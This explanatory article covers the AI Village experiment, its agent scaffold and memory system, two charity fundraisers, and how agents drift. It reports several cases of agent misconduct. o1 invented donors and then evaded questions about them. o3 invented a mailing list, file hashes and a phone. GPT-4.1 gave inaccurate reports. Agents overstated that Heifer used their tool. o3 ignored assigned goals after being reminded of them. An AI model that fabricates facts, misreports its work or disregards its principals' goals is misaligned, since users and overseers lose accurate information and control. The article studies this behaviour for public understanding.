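# The AI Village experiment and what it can show about drift in AI agents

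## What the AI Village is and how its agents work

The AI Village is a public experiment in which a group of AI agents work on open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, organising an event or selling T-shirts. Each agent is a language model running in a loop in which it acts on a computer, sees the result and acts again. The models are the same ones that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies offer to the public. Each agent has its own internet-connected computer, and all of them share a group chat. The experiment has run on weekdays since the beginning of April 2025, and anyone can watch it live or replay it on its website. Some agents have stayed for many months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025 and was still there in November 2026. This makes the Village well suited to studying whether an agent changes over a long stretch of work.

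### Who runs it, and how large it is

The Village is run by AI Digest, which publishes interactive explainers and demonstrations about AI. AI Digest is a project of Sage, a US charity that also makes forecasting tools. The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the whole process. AI Digest tried a much smaller version, with four agents that shared one goal and ran for about two hours a day. The agents were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Their first task was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could.

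The makers have given two reasons for running the AI Village. In a June 2025 funding application, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, AI Digest put public understanding first. It hoped to inform policy professionals and members of the educated public who follow AI, and through them to improve the decisions of governments and AI companies. The second reason is closer to research. Tekofsky points out in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that standard benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings and give little idea of what an agent does when it has a computer, the internet and an instruction like "raise money for charity".

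The project's backers do not all agree on which reason should come first. Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 to it through the funding platform Manifund, argued in the comments under AI Digest's application that the Village was above all a scientific project, but was not yet doing its science well. Becker did not know how far to trust the set-up and called the effective sample size "tiny". Adding agents has not fixed the small sample size, because the Village normally runs only one instance of each model (one running copy with its own memory).

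There are certainly more agents now. At the end of 2025, eleven were running for four hours a day. For 2026, Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs, gives 27 agents and eight hours a day in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project's newsletter, AI Village, also gives eight hours (nine to five, Pacific time) but still has an older figure of "over 15" agents. AI Digest's public *AI Village dataset* has records for 31 agents, including some that have left. If 27 is right, the total daily running time across all agents has gone from 8 hours to 216.

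In June 2026, the Village cost roughly $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure, excluding salaries, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. The agents still ran for four hours a day then, so the present cost is presumably higher. The 2025 application requested between $0.8 million and $2.3 million to run all of AI Digest for a year, and estimated that running the Village around the clock would cost about $500,000 more. By late November 2026, AI Digest was also offering other people grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for work on the Village's data, according to its home page, *Interactive AI explainers*.

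### One cycle of an agent

A language model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it needs surrounding code, called the scaffold, to carry out actions such as clicking. The scaffold also supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory system. AI Digest has not published the Village's scaffold, so what follows is based mainly on Binksmith's description.

Suppose an agent is adding a T-shirt to an online shop. The Village's server starts by assembling a prompt in three parts. The first part, written by the staff, describes the agent's situation, the tools it can use and the current goal. The second is the agent's memory, which consists of notes it has written itself. The third covers recent events: new messages in the group chat, the agent's latest actions, and its chain of thought for those actions. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts, and outsiders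 can sometimes see only a summary of it.

The model's output follows a fixed format that names one tool and the details the tool needs, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The server carries out the click on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot, and sends the model a new prompt that includes the screenshot. If the screenshot shows the shop's "add product" form, the model outputs the next action, perhaps typing the name of the shirt, and the cycle repeats. In a comment under *Season Recap of the Village*, a member of the team listed the basic actions of the early scaffold as moving the mouse to given pixel coordinates, clicking, typing, scrolling and waiting. The team had built that scaffold on a test version of Anthropic's software for computer use.

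If a click lands a few pixels off, the screen doesn't change, and the model has to judge from the screenshot whether it missed or the website failed. Agents have often judged wrongly. In September 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, they could not reproduce 48% of the "bugs" they had reported.

By late November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 358,414 computer actions in 2,038 active hours, or about one every 20 seconds, according to AI Digest's page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. At each step, the model started with only its training and the prompt, with no private memory of the step before. The agent loses anything the server leaves out of the prompt, unless it happens to see it again on a screen or in the chat.

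The scaffold is nearly the same for every agent. Gemini agents receive two extra instructions because they kept making the same mistakes: to look up a button's exact coordinates before clicking it, and never to call two tools in one reply. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works only through typed commands and sometimes asks other agents to handle a graphical page for it. Differences in behavior between two agents may therefore come from their scaffolds as well as their models.

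### Memory consolidation

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a few hours of clicks, screenshots and chat would fill it. The Village deals with this through memory consolidation. After about 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to use a "consolidate" tool, and the agent writes a note of everything it wants to remember from the session. The scaffold adds the note to the end of the existing memory. The agent then starts a new session with only the updated memory, which is included in the prompt, and recent events.

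As an agent adds notes, its memory grows and would eventually leave no room for anything else. When the memory exceeds a maximum length, the scaffold prompts the agent to write a shorter version of all of it. The staff encourage agents to keep as much as they can, and the scaffold rejects a version that is too short, so that an agent can't delete most of its memory in one careless rewrite.

The agents found the lower limit on memory length by experiment. On 25 May 2026 the staff gave them a day to improve their memories. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. The attempt failed, and the rewrite prompt gave a minimum of 7,500 characters for a new memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier succeeded with 6,486 characters, because the minimum applies only to forced rewrites and not to ordinary consolidation.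 The details are somewhat uncertain, because a model wrote the account and it also describes Claude Opus 4.5 shrinking its memory to 500 words that day. Adding notes could not have shortened the memory, and a forced rewrite should have blocked one that short. Either the account is wrong on this point or the scaffold allows more than the staff's description suggests.

Each agent chooses what information to keep, and its choices can be odd. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. An agent may recover lost information by chance, from another agent or from a file in one of its own projects. It can also use a history search tool. The agent asks a question about a range of dates, and a second AI reads the full chat transcript for those days and writes an answer. The tool helps only if the agent suspects that something is missing. Kozobarich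 found that the searchable record did not become part of the group's working memory, and that agents wrote guides and lists of lessons but later failed to consult them.

Agents also don't always follow the notes in their memory. During the memory day, Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent the same feedback to a colleague twice, although its memory contained a rule against doing so. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves", and several agents responded by turning their rules into checklists and small programs. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that blocked a chat message until the agent had filled in a four-part note about it.

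Notes can also cause the opposite problem by working too well. Suppose an agent is planning an event and wants to know how many people a café can hold. The café's website doesn't give a figure. The agent reasons in its chain of thought that places of this size seat about 40, and it puts 40 in the plan for the time being. When it reaches its fortieth action, it consolidates and writes the note "Café seats about 40 (my estimate, check with owner)." The screenshot of the website and the reasoning disappear with the old session, but the note still includes the warning that the figure is an estimate to check.

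Some days later the memory is too long and the agent has to rewrite it. To save space among dozens of other lines, it shortens this one to "Café capacity: 40." From then on the agent treats the number as a fact. It turns away the forty-first guest and announces the limit in the group chat, where other agents copy it into their memories. If one of them grows suspicious and searches the history, the search may well return the announcement, which looks like confirmation. No agent has lied. The number was a guess in the first session and was labelled as one in the second, but the label was lost when the agent shortened the line.

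One real entry in AI Digest's memory records, by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a software project as complete, with 41 tests passing and none failing. That may be true, but the entry doesn't include the test output, so a later session has only the agent's claim to go on. Kozobarich describes how, after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains and the next session treats it as fact. In one case she cites, the agents offered a web tool for finding welfare benefits to Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, and received a polite and probably automatic refusal. They recast the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and wrote it into memory as something to include in all later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool.

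The longer an agent stays in the Village, the more often this can happen. If the current rule of consolidating memory about every 40 actions had always applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer actions alone would have triggered about 9,000 consolidations.

### How the agents get their goals

The staff usually set a new goal on a Monday. They send a message to the group chat and put a reminder of the goal in the system prompt, the standing text at the top of every prompt. The message that opened the memory day is typical. In it, the staff told the agents that their previous goal, running a YouTube channel, was over and that they could note this in their memories. They assigned the agents to two chat rooms, one for the most capable model of each leading developer and one for the rest, and then explained the new task and how long it would last. The staff then mostly keep out of the way. Binksmith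 says they usually send one to four further steering messages a week.

Most goals apply to the whole Village, and the dataset lists about 45 of them. Agents can also have their own goals, which the scaffold shows below the common one. This partly brings back Kokotajlo's original idea. For instance, when AI Digest last updated its page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that agent's task was to gather as many followers as possible on a site called delve.town. In some weeks the staff let the agents choose their own goals.

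An agent keeps its memory when the goal changes. An agent that spent three weeks selling T-shirts starts a chess tournament with its notes on T-shirts, on which colleagues it found reliable, and on which websites it believes are broken. In November 2026, when the goal was to take a census of the world's AI agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory included that goal, but it also listed the fiction and poetry Gemini had written under an earlier goal and named the agent that had acted as its publisher. It described Gemini's recent past as "a story of transformation forged in public failure" and gave the numbers of four failed contributions to the census project. All of this was in the prompt every time Gemini decided where to click.

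### What can change in an agent, and what to call it

The Village does not train its models. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a given prompt, stay the same however long the agent works. An agent therefore cannot change through practice, as a person would over a year in a job. In 2026 the agents trained a separate model as one of their projects, but this did not change their own weights. The team also does not reward or select its agents for success at their goals, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, its post comparing misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents with its own observations.

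If an agent behaves differently in November than it did in June, then, the difference must have another cause. The text in its prompt may have changed, especially its memory. It may have new tools or new surroundings, such as different agents in the chat, a different goal, or a website with a new layout. The company that provides the model may also have changed it without changing its name. Chance plays a part too, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a chance result recorded in memory can keep affecting what the agent does.

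*Behavioural drift* is a lasting change in how one agent acts, whatever the cause, so one afternoon of unusual behaviour does not count. The agent that loses the note about its Twitter account and never tweets again has drifted in this sense. It stopped because it no longer had the information, and nothing suggests that it came to care less about publicity.

*Value drift* is narrower and much harder to establish. It is a lasting change in what one agent pursues or gives weight to that a new model, instruction, tool or situation does not explain. For example, an agent that raises money for charity might at first refuse to exaggerate, even when exaggeration would bring in donations. It would show value drift if, six months later, it regularly sacrificed accuracy for donations with the same model, instructions and tools and in much the same circumstances. A change caused by the agent's own accumulated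 notes still counts as value drift, and with fixed weights, those notes are the most likely cause. But a false belief in memory can produce the same conduct. An agent that repeats an inflated claim because its notes present it as fact may value accuracy as much as it ever did.

A *confound* is something that changed along with the suspected cause and could explain the result instead. Suppose a Gemini agent misclicks less in its third month than in its first. The experience stored in its memory might explain the improvement, but so might the instruction about looking up coordinates, if the staff added it in the second month. Researchers can't separate the two explanations using this one agent's record. AI Digest keeps a dated log of scaffold changes for this purpose and asks researchers to read it before they draw conclusions about behaviour over time.

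An *existence proof* shows that a behaviour can happen, but not how often or why. In June 2025, for example, the agents brought 23 people together in Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear a story they had written. This shows that agents of that generation could organise a real event, at least with humans helping them in the chat, but one event is not enough to estimate a success rate or how much of the success was due to the helpers. Tekofsky applies the term to the Village as a whole and warns that another run might have turned out entirely differently. Her example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which noted one interface error after another in its memory during the T-shirt competition and came to expect that the next misclick would also be a fault in the system. She asks whether a fresh copy of the same model would have developed the same habit, which she could not determine from the Village's history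 because it had only one instance of the model, with one memory.

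## The charity fundraiser of 2025 and its repeat in 2026

The charity fundraiser, the Village's first goal, began on 2 April 2025, and the agents raised $1,984 in a little over five weeks. In April 2026 the staff set the same goal for a group of newer models, which raised $510. A great deal besides the models differed between the two runs, so the difference in totals may not reflect how the Village's agents had changed in a year.

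### What the first agents did

The four agents started with different ideas of a good charity. GPT-4o leaned towards the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, one of the agent profiles that a language model writes for the Village's website. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a Forbes ranking of the charities that receive the most private donations. o1 used research from GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good charities do per dollar. According to AI Digest's *o1*, the agent calculated that Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500. The agents chose Helen Keller International on the first day and added Malaria Consortium, with a separate donation page for European donors. They aimed to raise $3,500 for each, their estimate of what it cost either charity to save one life.

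Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the successful work. It set up the first donation page on the site JustGiving, opened a Twitter account and kept posting on it, held a public question-and-answer session and sent a press release. It also posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the money raised in 2025.

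Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted much the same things and usually failed. It tried and failed to create a JustGiving page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was creating one. It declined to tick a website's "I'm not a robot" box, although visitors in the chat urged it to. From about the thirteenth day it repeatedly announced that it was formatting a press release. AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes the model noticing that it was repeating itself, but the repetition continued.

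o1 took on Reddit. It tried to collect enough approval from other users to be allowed to post about the fundraiser, but Reddit suspended its account for being a bot. It also spent six days trying to email a press release as an attachment. In one session Gmail kept putting the subject line into the address field; in others o1 attached the wrong kind of file. When the staff asked about the "major donors" in its strategy, o1 described three philanthropists and a family foundation, none of which existed. Pressed further, it replied that it was not at liberty to confirm their identities.

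GPT-4o contributed least. It paused itself several days in a row, for reasons the staff could not work out, and it often opened a drawing program when trying to open its email. It also drafted a list of rewards for donors, such as a public thank-you once the total reached $500.

Some failures were common to the whole group. The agents wrote so many planning documents and progress trackers that the staff had to urge them to do something else. They also misunderstood their own situation. Tekofsky describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an email to thank donors and made up an address to send it to. A person had to explain that the address did not exist. On Day 35 the agents discovered that each had its own computer, after weeks of assuming they shared one.

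The people in the chat both helped and distracted the agents. They corrected mistakes like the invented address, and one offered to match other people's donations. But they also persuaded Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make a video game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach mathematics in Spanish.

### Three replacements in 22 days

Only one of the four agents that started the fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took part throughout. According to AI Digest's timeline, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. (Tekofsky's recap puts these changes on the 12th, 13th and 23rd days, so it must count some days differently.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet had turned down a visitor's suggestion that it be upgraded, saying it was comfortable continuing as it was.

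The newcomers behaved differently from the agents they replaced. GPT-4.1 stayed awake, but it gave incorrect reports of what the others were doing, dropped tasks it had taken on and wrote documents that nobody used, until the staff asked it to go back to sleep. o3 made images for the campaign. Gemini 2.5 Pro got around the agents' recurring trouble with sharing files by sending a banner image through LimeWire.

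GPT-4o did almost nothing, and within days its replacement, GPT-4.1, was doing far too much. This would look like a striking case of behavioural drift to anyone who thought of both models as "the GPT agent", but the replacement explains the difference even if neither model changed.

### When the money came in

Helen Keller International received $1,481 and Malaria Consortium received $503, which add up to the $1,984 reported in the timeline. Tekofsky's recap gives the same two amounts and rounds the total to $2,000 in its title.

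The departing agents' memories show roughly when the money arrived. GPT-4o's last memory lists a total of $355, and o1's, from about the same time, lists $400. By 23 April, the day before it left, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recorded $1,678. If these notes were up to date, about $1,300 came in over roughly eight days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro joined after donors had given about 85% of the final sum. After that, the Helen Keller total grew by about $30, while Malaria Consortium's roughly doubled.

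These are the agents' own notes, and they contain errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures for the two charities, $1,451 and $253.17, add up to $1,704, and its notes list three supporters for Malaria Consortium in one line and four in another. The general pattern is probably still right, since the figures fit the final totals.

The surge does not show that the newly arrived GPT-4.1 and o3 were better fundraisers than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was running the Twitter account the whole time, and a donation may come days after the post that prompted it. A single generous donor could also account for much of the increase.

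At least some of the money probably came from people who were already watching the agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes list two of the donors to Malaria Consortium as ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, and visitors to the Village's chat had the same kind of name, such as GrandPorpoise. One of the two donors left the message "Good job Claude!"

### The repeat in April 2026

For the Village's first anniversary, the staff wanted to run the best available models for about as long as the first fundraiser, which had lasted 66 hours. The second fundraiser ran four hours a day until late April. If it ran every weekday from 2 to 24 April, it lasted about 68 hours.

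Four agents did most of the campaigning: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve agents took part at first, but the older models later spent their time on a role-playing game in a separate chat room. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined the campaign in its last days. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and set a target of $5,000.

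Early in the campaign, the staff imposed a restriction on the agents that the first group did not have. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a report that Gemini 3.1 Pro posted on DEV, a site for software developers, quotes the order: "No unsolicited outreach to humans." The order also covered posting on websites that had shown no interest in hearing from the agents. Gemini cancelled a post on a site for entrepreneurs, and the agents could no longer use Hacker News or the EA Forum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) had already announced the campaign on the EA Forum, where a reply warned that such comments might count as spam.

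The agents could still ask the staff to approve a particular message. gemini-3-1-pro (2026) explained in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that several requests were waiting for an answer by the time the total stood at $320. The staff then introduced a tool for these requests, but a bug lost everything the agents submitted on the tool's first day.

With few ways to reach people, the agents turned to other AI agents. They had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village for an earlier goal, and they kept doing so. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that most of their promotion that year was aimed at AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Their contact with the world of AI agents did help bring in some donations. One came from a person whose own Claude agent had met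 the Village's agents during the earlier goal, and another from someone who had helped Gemini verify its account on a social network for agents.

The second group produced far more than the first. AI Digest's summary of the campaign, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, lists a 29-page website, two YouTube videos, a trivia quiz, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that readers could unlock once donations reached $500. In gemini-3-1-pro (2026), *New YouTube Video*, the agent offered to review people's code in return for donations.

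People still played some part in the process. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had treated as impossible, and suggested that the agents build a game. The supporter also objected that the campaign's thank-you letters felt dishonest because the agents had not written them individually. The agents made changes in response to these comments.

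For the first two weeks, the agents were also trying to beat the wrong total. They had read on one agent's page that the 2025 fundraiser raised $232, and on 10 April gemini-3-1-pro (2026) announced in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* that they had beaten it with $235 from six donors. The staff corrected the mistake on 14 April (Day 378), and the campaign continued.

The 2026 fundraiser closed with $510 from 17 donors. The donation page that Claude Opus 4.6 opened, *AI Village Turns 1* (claude.opus.46.model, 2026), shows $505, and the charity's page on the same site, *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, lists 16 supporters. The remaining $5 and the seventeenth donor probably came through the charity's own system, where the agents also accepted donations.

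### What the comparison supports

The table compares the two runs. The donor figures for 2025 come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory as of 23 April, so they leave out the last two weeks.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May | 2 April to late April |
| Running time | 66 hours | About 68 hours (estimate) |
| Main agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, later replaced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
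| Earlier Village goals in memory | None | Several, including contact with outside agents |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Visitors in the chat | Yes | No |
| Contacting strangers | Agents tried Reddit, the press and the EA Forum | Only with the staff's approval, from early in the campaign |
| Donors | About 20 by 23 April | 17 |
| Average gift | About $85 by 23 April | $30 |
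| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |

Tekofsky thinks the total was lower because people were less excited. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025, but by 2026 the staff had closed the chat to them, so they could no longer talk to the agents or help them. AI agents had also become an ordinary part of many people's work, and a fundraiser run by agents was less novel. The names in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes fit the first part of this account, as do the messages that donors left in 2026, several of which congratulate the agents and hardly mention the charity.

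AI Digest's summary of the campaign puts more weight on practical obstacles: approval for outreach was slow, the sites open to the agents were soon saturated, and donations depended on people happening to find the campaign. Both accounts may be true, and the second run offers no good way to test them separately. The chat was closed throughout, so there is no open period to compare. The outreach rule came in after the campaign had begun, but only five people had donated when Gemini reported the rule, too few to compare donations before and after.

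The donor counts slightly weaken the explanation that people lost interest. About as many people gave in 2026 as had given by 23 April 2025, but they gave much less on average. Seventeen gifts of the earlier average size would have raised more than $1,400. Fading novelty could make people less generous, but with so few donors, two or three large gifts in 2025 could also explain much of the difference. In that case, the gap between the totals would be partly luck.

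The comparison is clearly not a good measure of capability. The 2026 agents raised a quarter as much money as the 2025 agents, but they built better websites, made videos and programmed games, and Tekofsky rejects the idea that the 2025 models were the better fundraisers. The totals do not isolate skill at persuading people either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025 and GPT-5.4 gained barely ten in 2026, but Claude had an audience in the chat and was a novelty to the public.

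The comparison is even less useful for studying drift, since none of the four main campaigners of 2026 had been in the Village in April 2025. o3 had left in November 2025, according to AI Digest's *o3*, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only agent from the first fundraiser still in the Village. It had joined that fundraiser late, and in 2026 it was in the room for older models, so its work in April 2025 is hardly comparable with its work in April 2026 either.

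A smaller episode from the second run shows more about how an agent can change. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that discussions on some sites for agents went in circles, and it noted in its memory which threads to avoid, which was a sensible way to save time. When it later rewrote its memory to shorten it, the note became a warning that these threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky's team traced the warning to its origin by looking at the memory from before the rewrite. The model and the advice to avoid the threads were the same, but the reason had changed from wasted effort to a threat to the agent's sanity, and Gemini had only the new reason in its later sessions.

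## o3's invented contact list and the agents that left their assigned goals

After the 2025 fundraiser, the staff let the agents choose their next goal. The agents proposed an interactive story. When the staff suggested that this was rather modest for a team of frontier models, the agents combined it with an idea from Twitter, a gathering of 100 people. From 15 May 2025 their goal was to "write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person". They held the event, but first they spent about eight hours looking for a contact list that o3 had made up. Over the following months, o3 also became the Village's best-known example of an agent working on something other than its goal.

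### The event and the list

The AI Village newsletter's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes a quick start. GPT-4.1 wrote a science fiction story called *Resonance* in the group chat, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides. o3 invented a budget and began looking for a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area. Over the next 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue. It also claimed to have a phone, which no agent had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that on 10 June the staff told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park. o3 picked Dolores Park.

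Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and started advertising. Then o3 announced that there was a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

All four agents now searched for the missing names. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. Such a hash is computed from a file's contents, so quoting one implies that somebody has the file. Visitors in the chat repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept looking. Claude Opus 4, which had joined the Village in late May, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the staff's help desk. On 13 June the staff told the agents that their form had not lost any responses, explaining that "one of you hallucinated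 that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

The two accounts give different dates for the search. AI Digest's page on the goal, which a language model wrote, puts it on 3 June, before the agents had settled on a park. AI Village places it after that decision and gives its length as four days. The later date fits better, because the four working days from 10 June to the staff's message on 13 June, at two hours a day, add up to the eight hours that Tekofsky reports in her review of 2025. The whole goal ran for 48 hours, so the list took up about a sixth of the agents' time.

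Three days after the staff's message, Claude Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight real replies. Larissa Schiavo saw a tweet from the agents and offered to host. Schiavo worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. On 18 June Schiavo read the story aloud in the park while the audience voted on plot turns, and Claude Opus 4 corrected a slide during the reading. AI Village gives the attendance as 23, and AI Digest's page gives it as about 25. Schiavo gives both "20-odd" and "25 or so" in *PRIMARY HOPE*, so the difference is probably due to loose counting. Most attendees were Schiavo's acquaintances or other people interested in AI safety. o3 had told Schiavo that it could phone, or come to the park and read the story itself.

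### How a placeholder can become a fact

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky proposes that when o3 lacks a piece of data, it makes up a plausible value so that it can get on with the task. Tekofsky suggests that when o3 later shortens its memory, it drops the label marking the value as made up, as with the café's capacity, and the other agents copy the value as fact.

There is good evidence that o3 made up data readily. Tekofsky's team compared the models and found that o3 was unusually prone to inventing data and then forgetting that it had done so. When the team gave o3 a fresh memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed an invented name and password. In another run with fresh memories, the team asked agents to build personal websites, and o3 built its site around an invented person, Alex Doe. Because o3 had no earlier memories in these runs, its tendency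 to invent did not require a long stay in the Village. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did something similar on the first day of its brief stay, announcing that the draft of *Resonance* was about 4,500 words long without having opened it.

The evidence that o3 forgot a label is weaker for the contact list. In its accounts, AI Digest doesn't trace the 93 people to a note that marked them as provisional, and according to AI Village's account, o3 invented them "for no apparent reason". o3 may have treated the list as real from the moment it first mentioned it, in which case its memory only preserved the error.

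Memory does help explain why corrections had so little effect. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports of faulty websites, where a correction adds one line to a memory that already contains dozens of entries contradicting it. When a visitor denied that the list existed, the agents still had apparent evidence for it in several memories, an empty file with the right name, and o3's hashes. An agent that checked with the others would have found that they believed in the list too.

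None of the agents had abandoned the goal while they searched for the list. A list of 93 interested people would have been very useful for filling a park, so looking for it was reasonable if it existed. The agents falsely believed that it did, and nothing suggests that they had started to give the event less priority.

### o3 and its spreadsheets

Other episodes are harder to interpret because the agent's work did not serve its goal at all. The agent may have *abandoned* the goal, meaning it knew that its work did not serve the goal and carried on anyway. Or it may have *lost track* of the goal and continued with old work without noticing that the work no longer had a purpose. The two can look the same to an observer. The agent may also have behaved this way since its first days, in which case the behavior is a bad habit rather than drift.

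o3's habit goes back at least to its first goal. It joined the charity fundraiser in April 2025 and, according to AI Digest, set up the spreadsheet for tracking donations. At the end of June, the agents had to compete by opening online shops. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, reports that for the first few days o3 didn't open one. It gave the other agents technical support instead, much of it invented, until the staff reminded it of the goal.

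The next goal, from 18 July to 12 August, was to design a benchmark for AI agents and take it. o3 called itself the custodian of the "Master Benchmark Scoresheet". On 30 July it set out to restore one deleted row, A-009, by going through old versions of the spreadsheet. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* describes how o3 collapsed groups of entries and dragged a tiny scrollbar that kept jumping back. In one message, o3 called part of this work "pure navigation progress". It was still scrolling when the goal ended nine working days later. The row was related to the goal because the spreadsheet listed the benchmark tasks, but o3 had lost its sense of how much the row mattered. This is closer to losing track than to abandoning the goal.

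The clearest case began on 18 August, when the staff asked the agents to complete as many games as they could in five days. The staff also told them that the environmental data project they had started during their holiday was over and that they should update their memories. According to AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), 35 minutes later o3 began searching its browser history for an "Environment Matrix" spreadsheet from that project to fix the sharing settings.

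The staff noticed on the first day and told o3 to follow the goal. It played 2048, a number puzzle, for one session and announced that it would continue. Then it went back to spreadsheets and did nothing else for the rest of the week. It kept reporting that the file would appear "within the next screen or two", and it was still scrolling four minutes before the contest ended on 22 August.

The following week had no assigned goal, so o3 broke no instruction by continuing its search. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes o3 running database queries on the browser history and finally asking the help desk to recover the file. On 28 August the staff replied that the spreadsheet had "never existed", and o3 started building a replacement.

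The staff were wrong about this. Binksmith had also thought that the spreadsheet probably didn't exist, but in September Tekofsky reported that it did. o3 had forgotten to name it. Unlike the 93-person contact list, then, the spreadsheet was real, and o3's mistake was to keep working on a project that the staff had ended.

Binksmith's explanation is that o3 added the new goal to its memory without removing the old to-do items. Every prompt then contained both, and o3 treated the old items as current. This explains most of o3's behavior that week, but it explains less well what o3 did after the reminder, when it had just acknowledged the new goal and could hardly have forgotten it. Perhaps o3 considered both tasks current and gave the older one more weight. That would be a change of goal only if o3 had earlier put assigned goals first, which its conduct in the shop competition makes doubtful.

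### GPT-5's similar habit

GPT-5 joined the Village on the first day of the games week. It chose Minesweeper after about a minute and never came close to winning. It also spent one and a half of the five days on a scoresheet for the contest, mostly trying to share it with the other agents. The scoresheet was related to the games but didn't help GPT-5 complete one.

In early September Tekofsky wrote that GPT-5 seemed free of the earlier OpenAI models' problems, but warned that it was too soon to tell. By February 2026 Tekofsky was calling GPT-5 and o3 "notorious" for neglecting their goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. The later judgement rests on five more months of observation, and GPT-5 had already made a spreadsheet in its first week, so the two statements don't establish that GPT-5 deteriorated.

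AI Digest's *GPT-5* describes a later form of the habit, in an agent that documented everything with screenshots, hashes and archived copies. In July 2026 its goal was to be the village prankster. It made small visual effects that other agents could add to their web pages, then checked hundreds of times whether the pages for its bigger surprises had gone online. When the staff objected to its record-keeping, it replied that its "evidence discipline" had become "overbearing" and conceded that silent watching "may undershoot actual surprise". The record-keeping continued after the prankster goal ended on 9 November.

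These admissions suggest that GPT-5 had not deliberately given up the goal, since it could see the mismatch once someone pointed it out. But they are weak evidence, because language models often agree with a criticism whether or not it describes what happened, and GPT-5's habit continued after it agreed.

### The Substack goal of November 2025

On 17 November 2025 the staff asked each agent to start a blog on Substack, find an audience and write posts in response to other bloggers. Seven agents had published something by the first evening. After that, many of them spent much of their time repairing software unrelated to blogging.

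The software was left over from October, when the goal was to reduce global poverty. It included a script that GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, was supposed to run automatically. The script's settings were in YAML, a format in which one misplaced space can break a file. o3 led the repairs, and other agents stopped working on their blogs to help. According to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), at least 17 runs failed in a row. Some of o3's corrections could not have worked, because it was editing a copy of the file in the wrong folder.

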